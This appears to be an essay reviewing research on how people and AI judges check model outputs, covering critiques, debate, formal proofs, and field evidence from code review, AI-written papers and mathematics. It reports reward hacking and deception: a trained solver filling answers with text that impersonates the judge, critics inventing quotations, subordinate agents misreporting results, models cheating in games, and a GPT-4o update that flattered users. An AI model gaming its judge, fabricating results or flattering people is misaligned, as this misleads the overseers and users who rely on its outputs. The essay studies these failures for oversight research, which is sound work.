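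Cheating in these games is only indirect evidence about judgment exploits. The planted solution is correct, so a model that copies it doesn't need to get a plausible wrong answer past a judge. Copying also takes about the same effort at every level, whereas a convincing wrong proof may be harder to write for a harder problem. The researchers didn't train the models on the games, so the results show what the models already tended to do, not what they would learn from training on a faulty reward.

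The games show that models may choose a shortcut more often when an honest attempt is less likely to succeed. In the checking-time formula, a lower success rate likewise favours the plausible wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of judges. However, its tricks contained no real mathematics, so it doesn't show whether subtle mistakes also become more common on harder problems.

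### How long people need to check

Pandit and colleagues found that their experts took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 to review the marks, with some solutions taking as long as four hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write a solution. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours to solve three problems, or 90 minutes each, which is about as long as the experts spent grading one solution.

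These times are an imperfect measure of the effort needed to check a solution. The experts had to mark every step, including those after the first error, whereas a judge who only has to accept or reject a solution could stop at the first error. The experts also had the official solutions, mathematical software and language models to help them. The 90 minutes is an imperfect measure of solving time too, because many contestants fail to solve the problems in the time allowed. Pandit and colleagues give only an average for a set of very hard problems, so their figures don't show how grading time changes with difficulty.

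Kirchner et al. and Wen et al. both set time limits for their human judges, so their experiments don't show how long a reliable check would take. Kirchner et al. found that accuracy dropped most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which suggests that people find solutions to such problems harder to judge in a fixed time. But this result comes from one set of fairly easy problems and an older model.

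Researchers have measured both kinds of error in models used as checkers across a range of task difficulty, mostly with models that are no longer among the strongest. None of these studies measured how the time people need to check current models' work changes with difficulty. Researchers could measure this by giving people one current model's answers to tasks of varying difficulty, varying the time allowed, and recording the false positive rate for each combination. The experiment would also test Christiano's expectation that, as reviews get longer, doing good work eventually becomes easier than fooling the reviewer, and it would show whether the time required remains practical on the hardest tasks.

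## Experiments that make checking cheaper

Checking becomes more efficient if a judge accepts fewer wrong outputs without spending more time. In the checking-time formula, this means lowering *T*, the average time needed to find an error. If developers train a model on that judge's verdicts, the false positive rate also has to stay low while the model learns what the judge accepts. Many experiments have measured how much a judge's verdicts improve with help, but few have trained a model against a judge who receives that help.

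### Written critiques

Confirming a flaw is usually quicker than finding it, so a model that points out flaws could save a judge much of the work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries by imitating human critiques. They then asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to accept, edit or ignore.

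The writers of some summaries had deliberately hidden a flaw. People working alone found it 27 per cent of the time, and people given critiques found it 45 per cent of the time, each with a standard error of about 5 points. People took about as long with critiques as without them. The critiques didn't noticeably increase the share of invalid complaints either. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71 per cent of people's complaints valid when they had critiques to help them and 73 per cent when they didn't.

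Saunders and colleagues also compared the models' ability to detect flaws with their ability to explain them. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each had a flaw or its written critiques, which a person had rated for seriousness. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, so the models may have detected flaws that they didn't explain. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

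The gap also appeared on 3SAT puzzles, where a critique only has to name one condition that the solution breaks. But on addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the estimates. For summaries, a model might also predict a flaw from the writing style without having found one.

OpenAI later trained critic models to find bugs in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and ranked critiques of the altered programs. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with RLHF. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

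The models also raised many more false alarms than people did, including bugs that didn't exist and trivial complaints. Longer lists of complaints included more real bugs but also more false alarms. People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data.

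Critics did not significantly help with a more direct test of judgment, in which contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two programs for a hard competition problem without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many programs to find a correct one for each problem, but only one critique per program. A critic that finds bugs in ordinary code therefore may not help where correct answers are rare.

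The code study also complicates the idea that critics detect errors they don't report. The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect altered programs and looked at the tenth of cases where it was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54 per cent of these cases. A model's verdict and its explanation can each reveal errors that the other misses.

Neither study trained a model on judgments people made with the help of critiques. McAleese and colleagues say this would be the ideal test but would cost too much. They also note that critics may introduce consistent mistakes into the training data.

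### Answering questions with a model's help

A judge can also question a model and decide what to believe. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* with "sandwiching", which uses tasks that a model does better than typical participants but worse than experts. The participants work with the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the participants' answers with the correct ones.

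Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the whole story, but they could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that had access to it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the assistant could supply specialised knowledge.

| Task | Help from the model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed QuALITY | No | 38% | 48.6% | 17 |
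| Timed QuALITY | Yes | 75% | 76.8% | 7 |
| MMLU | No | 54% | 57.2% | 6 |
| MMLU | Yes | 80% | 75.4% | 12 |

Calibration error is the average difference, in points, between how confident people were and how often they were right, across five levels of confidence.

On QuALITY, the model's help raised people's confidence by 37 points and their accuracy by 28. Without help, they had been right more often than they expected, so the larger rise in confidence brought their average confidence nearly in line with their accuracy. On MMLU, confidence rose by 26 points and accuracy by 18, and people ended up somewhat overconfident.

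High confidence was still an unreliable sign that an answer was correct. The researchers combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, and about 12 per cent of those answers were wrong. On MMLU, it had maximum confidence on 84 questions, and 19 per cent of those answers were wrong.

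The time limit on QuALITY was the same with and without the model, so the model's help produced more accurate answers in the same time. Participants using the model also outperformed the model alone, which scored 59.2 per cent, or 66.9 per cent when it reasoned first. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story, which takes much less time than reading the story.

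The experiment doesn't give a false positive rate, because people chose between four options instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. Each result comes from only four participants, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who did far better alone than the others. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of real work wouldn't. The researchers didn't change the model during the experiment or reward it for getting participants to agree with it. Wen and colleagues later rewarded a model for this, and its arguments for wrong answers to QuALITY questions became more convincing.

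### How debate could reduce a judge's work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other before a judge. One model defends an answer, the other attacks it, and whichever convinces the judge is rewarded. This encourages the opponent to point out any flaw it finds, and the judge may only have to check the point on which the debaters disagree.

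Suppose a debater claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £51,300, an opponent disagrees, and the judge has no time to add them all up. The debater states a total for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to £51,300. The opponent picks the half whose total it disputes, and the debater splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one receipt remains, and the judge compares it with the debater's figure. The judge has then done ten additions instead of 1,023. If the original total is wrong but each pair of totals adds up, at least one half must be wrong in every round, so an opponent who knows the right totals can lead the judge to a receipt that doesn't match the debater's figure.

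This works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. A dishonest debater could instead divide a false claim into 100 smaller claims that are all hard to check, one of which is false. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. If it picks one claim at random, it finds the false one only 1 per cent of the time. The judge can't accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

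Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments by changing the opponent's task. A prover divides the claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

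In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. It doesn't have to find the false one, and the prover may not be able to show that any one estimate is too low. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37 per cent, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

The same caution can defeat a correct argument. If all 100 claims are true but the estimator still gives each 99 per cent, the result is again 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be 90 per cent. The method therefore needs a stability condition, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest estimator can defeat an incorrect argument without this condition, but an honest prover needs it to win with a correct one. Without the condition,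 the judge, like Leike's strict overseer, may reject some correct work to keep out mistakes.

The theory applies to debaters that find a nearly optimal strategy, which trained language models may not do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters may still reveal information they should keep private, so a debate can reach a correct verdict and still cause harm.

### Whether a debate improves the verdict

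In early experiments on QuALITY, one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. But in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that when judges couldn't read the story, debate between language models led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

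Part of that gain may have come from the quotations the debaters supplied. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Another 2024 study, in which judges had the same information as the debaters, found smaller and more mixed effects. So debate can help a judge who lacks information, but it may not make it much easier to find a mistake in material the judge can already read.

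Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that one earlier AI judge believed a lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), he, Samuel Arnesen and a colleague trained a better-calibrated judge and then trained models to win debates before it. As the models became better at arguing, the judge's accuracy still increased significantly only with debate. But this judge, too, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

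Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole task and an answer written by a stronger model. The stronger model argued for its answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check which answers were correct.

In three of five model pairs, adding the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. The critic helped Gemini 3 Flash judge answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made no measurable difference when gpt-oss-20B judged answers by gpt-oss-120B.

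The critic helped only when it could classify answers more accurately than the judge and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment and check less. This explanation needs more tests because it rests on only five pairs. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain, so a single critique would have given nearly the same benefit with less computation.

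These models hadn't been trained against the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximates that training by sampling several answers or critiques and keeping the ones that do best in a debate. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting critiques that won more often improved it little further.

### Training both sides of a debate

The strongest evidence on whether the gain lasts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were correct, and this judge stayed fixed throughout training. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by the model being trained, which learned both to solve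 problems and to criticise solutions. For example, if six out of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts grew less accurate. About 30 per cent of the way through training, roughly 90 per cent of the solver's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts about as reliable as before, and the solver kept most of its gains.

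| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Its lasting accuracy matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

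Besides changing the critic, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and trained the solver to write solutions on only half of each batch. The solver therefore had less opportunity to exploit the judge in a given number of steps. It stopped improving well before training ended and did not then get worse. A slower run without the critic would show how much of that stability came from debate.

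The critic could exploit the judge too. The judge favoured long critiques, so without a word limit the critic wrote longer ones until it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and errors even under a limit. Letting the solver reply made that judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations to persuade.

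Two simpler ways to help the judge did worse than showing it one ordinary solution. Having it compare two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation, and splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually made exploitation worse.

When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth. Saunders and colleagues had found a related gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. Persuading the judge may be harder outside mathematics, where there is often no final answer that the judge can work out for itself.

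### Proofs of the wrong statement

A critic doesn't have to persuade anyone if it supplies a certificate, such as an input on which a faulty program fails. For a correct program, the certificate can be a formal proof. Someone writes the claim and its proof in an exact language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step against fixed rules. The software catches an invalid step even among thousands of obscure ones, and no person has to read the proof.

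The software establishes only that the proof supports the formal statement. Suppose a developer wants a proof that the function from the ten-minute review always returns the largest sum of any run of neighbouring entries. A model turns this into two conditions for every list:

- The result is at least as large as the sum of every run.
- The result is equal to the sum of some run.

These conditions don't rule out the faulty function if the formal definition of a run includes the empty run, which has no entries and a sum of zero. For [−4, −2], the function returns 0, which meets both conditions because the empty run has that sum and no run has a larger one. The function meets them for every other list too, because it starts its record at zero and raises it whenever it finds a larger sum. Lean would correctly accept a proof that the function meets the conditions, although the developer wanted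 −2 for [−4, −2].

If the formal statement required every run to contain at least one entry, no one could prove the false claim that the program is correct. The statement would then have to exclude the empty list, which has no such run. The developer could find the mistake by asking what result the formal statement requires for [−4, −2]. This is much less work than checking the program on every possible list, but someone still has to think of negative numbers.

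Tests have the same weakness, since someone has to decide what they should cover.

Whether proofs would remain useful when a model is trained to produce them depends on who writes the statement to be proved. If people fix a correct statement in advance, the model can earn the reward only by proving it, unless the proof checker has a fault. If the model also writes the statement and is rewarded for any valid proof, it can choose an easier one. For example, it could state only the first condition, which is met by a function that adds up all the positive entries, even though that function returns 9 instead of 8 for [4, −1, 5].

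Someone would then have to judge the statement, and a model could learn to write statements that merely look right. Reading a statement often takes far less time than reading a program or a long proof, especially in areas of mathematics with established definitions. But as Wentworth argued, writing an exact specification can be about as hard as writing the program. For a claim such as "this AI system is safe", researchers have no agreed formal statement to prove.

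## Evidence from software, research and mathematics in use

Records of AI use at work can show how much output people have to check and how much they accept. They seldom show how many accepted outputs are wrong, because someone would have to check them all again with a more reliable method. They also rarely show whether training caused the errors, because a company or journal usually sees the output of a finished model and has no version trained on a different reward to compare it with.

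### Software changes and their reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

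| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of this was due to AI. He et al. estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and with that of colleagues in the same months. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

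The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

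He and colleagues measured how long pull requests waited, not how many minutes people spent reading them. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from the first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging. That threshold was 114 hours at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The company sped up overall mainly by having more work bypass this kind of review.

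The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If reviewers spent the same total time on twice as many pull requests, each line of a typical one would get less than a third of the review time it did before. Whether reviewers worked longer hours is unknown.

### What a steady revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly, even though the large drop in human review might have let more faulty code through. The merge rate is weaker evidence of quality because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

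Developers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 merged changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 but developers notice only a quarter of them, they still revert 20. The revert rate stays the same, while the number of unnoticed faulty changes triples from 20 to 60.

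The measure also doesn't record whether AI wrote the reverted change. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were less likely to be reverts themselves, but this only means that developers rarely used AI to revert changes, or rarely applied the label when they did.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones, but He and colleagues lacked the records to determine which.

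One study found that in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The comparison would miss a fix by a colleague, and it doesn't show whether a fix touched the same code.

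He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some decline. That seems right, because a large increase in serious faults would probably have raised the revert rate, but a moderate increase in faults that take months to appear would not.

### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases than those without AI. App stores gained new apps, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

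Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that AI work is a poor replacement for the human work that remains. In a standard economic model with that elasticity and two equally important inputs, raising AI work alone by 180 per cent increases output by only 24 per cent, and no amount of AI work could increase it by more than 26 per cent.

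Review could be one of these bottlenecks, as the software company's records suggest. But people also decide what to build, combine the pieces and choose when to publish, so a gap between commits and releases doesn't show how much of the delay comes from checking.

### Two research papers and their expert reviewers

The most careful check in research so far covered only two papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two submissions to the NeurIPS conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers weren't public.

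The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in rented computers and wrote complete papers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if it had been submitted to the conference. The review form had fields for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall rating from 1 to 6. Reviewers did not have to rerun any experiments. One paper received a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

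The paper that received a 2 was about controlling a model's personality by changing its internal weights. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. The reviewer pointed out that this was potentially circular. The other paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes unreliable. After several signals from inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example" and recognised the agent's alternative method as largely a copy of two earlier ones.

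These reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues say that they studied only two papers because such grading takes experts days. Ordinary conference reviewers may have a few hours and less knowledge of the topic. In NeurIPS trials like the one Leike cited, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers that take little effort to produce and report only those that are accepted.

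The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the research team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the team published the reviews in full, and a second trial on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections but gave milder verdicts. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that models may judge research better than they produce it, but acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the system on some good papers too.

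The experts rejected both papers for faults they could see, so the trial provides little evidence about the errors that worried Bowkis and colleagues, which reviewers would miss. Kirgis and colleagues did not find significant reward hacking either. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

Text that takes little effort to produce may still make reviewers' work harder. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers used to treat polished prose as evidence of months of effort, and that AI has ended the connection between polish and effort. He claims, without measuring it, that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing.

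### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly puts the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

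Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking software. Confidence in the rest depends on other checks by OpenAI and on mathematicians who read the papers. As with Leike's strict overseer, even a low false positive rate could matter: if OpenAI's checks accepted 1 per cent of 3,600 wrong proofs, there would be 36 wrong results alongside at most 400 correct ones.

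OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification. The error rate can't be calculated from three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody knows how many manuscripts anyone had carefully read by then.

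Mathematicians have made very uneven progress since:

| Result | What happened | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on equations for fluid flow (September) | A team found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one | 4 weeks |
| "Quasi-Riemann hypothesis", on the zeros of the zeta function (October) | Experts unpacked the proof | 13 days |
| Special case of the Hodge conjecture, in geometry (October) | Still unchecked | More than 7 weeks |

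A Lean certificate doesn't verify a paper's proof if the formal proof it checked is a different one. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 formalising and verifying the solution, according to Mint. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems either.

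Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs. This proof had two advantages. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person had edited it to make it readable. The proof was also important enough to attract experts immediately. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human author would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Few of the other results are likely to get as much attention.

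The number theorist Dongryul Kim doubts that anyone understands the Hodge proof, but it has already simplified his work, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article. Researchers may therefore start to build on a result before anyone has checked it.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found another of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one prominent result as a "serious hallucination". If that result is correct, the model rejected correct work, an error that Zhou and colleagues found to be more common on hard problems. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions became unreadable when they trained a model only for correct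 answers, but the October release doesn't show whether similar training made these papers hard to read.

Proof checkers don't detect faults such as improper citation. Scientific American reports that experts spent days reading an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages and found that two of its most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade.

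Other mathematicians face the same work without Lean proofs. By June 2026, journal editors were complaining about plausible AI-written proofs with hard-to-find errors, according to a New York Times article quoted by Currier (2026). For a later claim about the Yang–Mills problem in physics, OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times.

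### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its own training signals had probably contributed to the failure.

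The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to show how much that reward contributed.

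Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The trial users were unlikely to notice the problem because the new reward measured something close to their approval.

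Flattery can lead someone to accept an error, as when a model's answer confirms a user's false claim. But an answer that praises a poor business plan or encourages someone's anger may contain nothing that the user could look up and find false. More time to check would help a reviewer find a hidden bug, but a user who enjoys being praised may understand the answer perfectly and might give it the same rating after an hour's thought. Developers can reduce accepted errors by making checking easier, but to reduce flattery they also have to reward something other than immediate approval.
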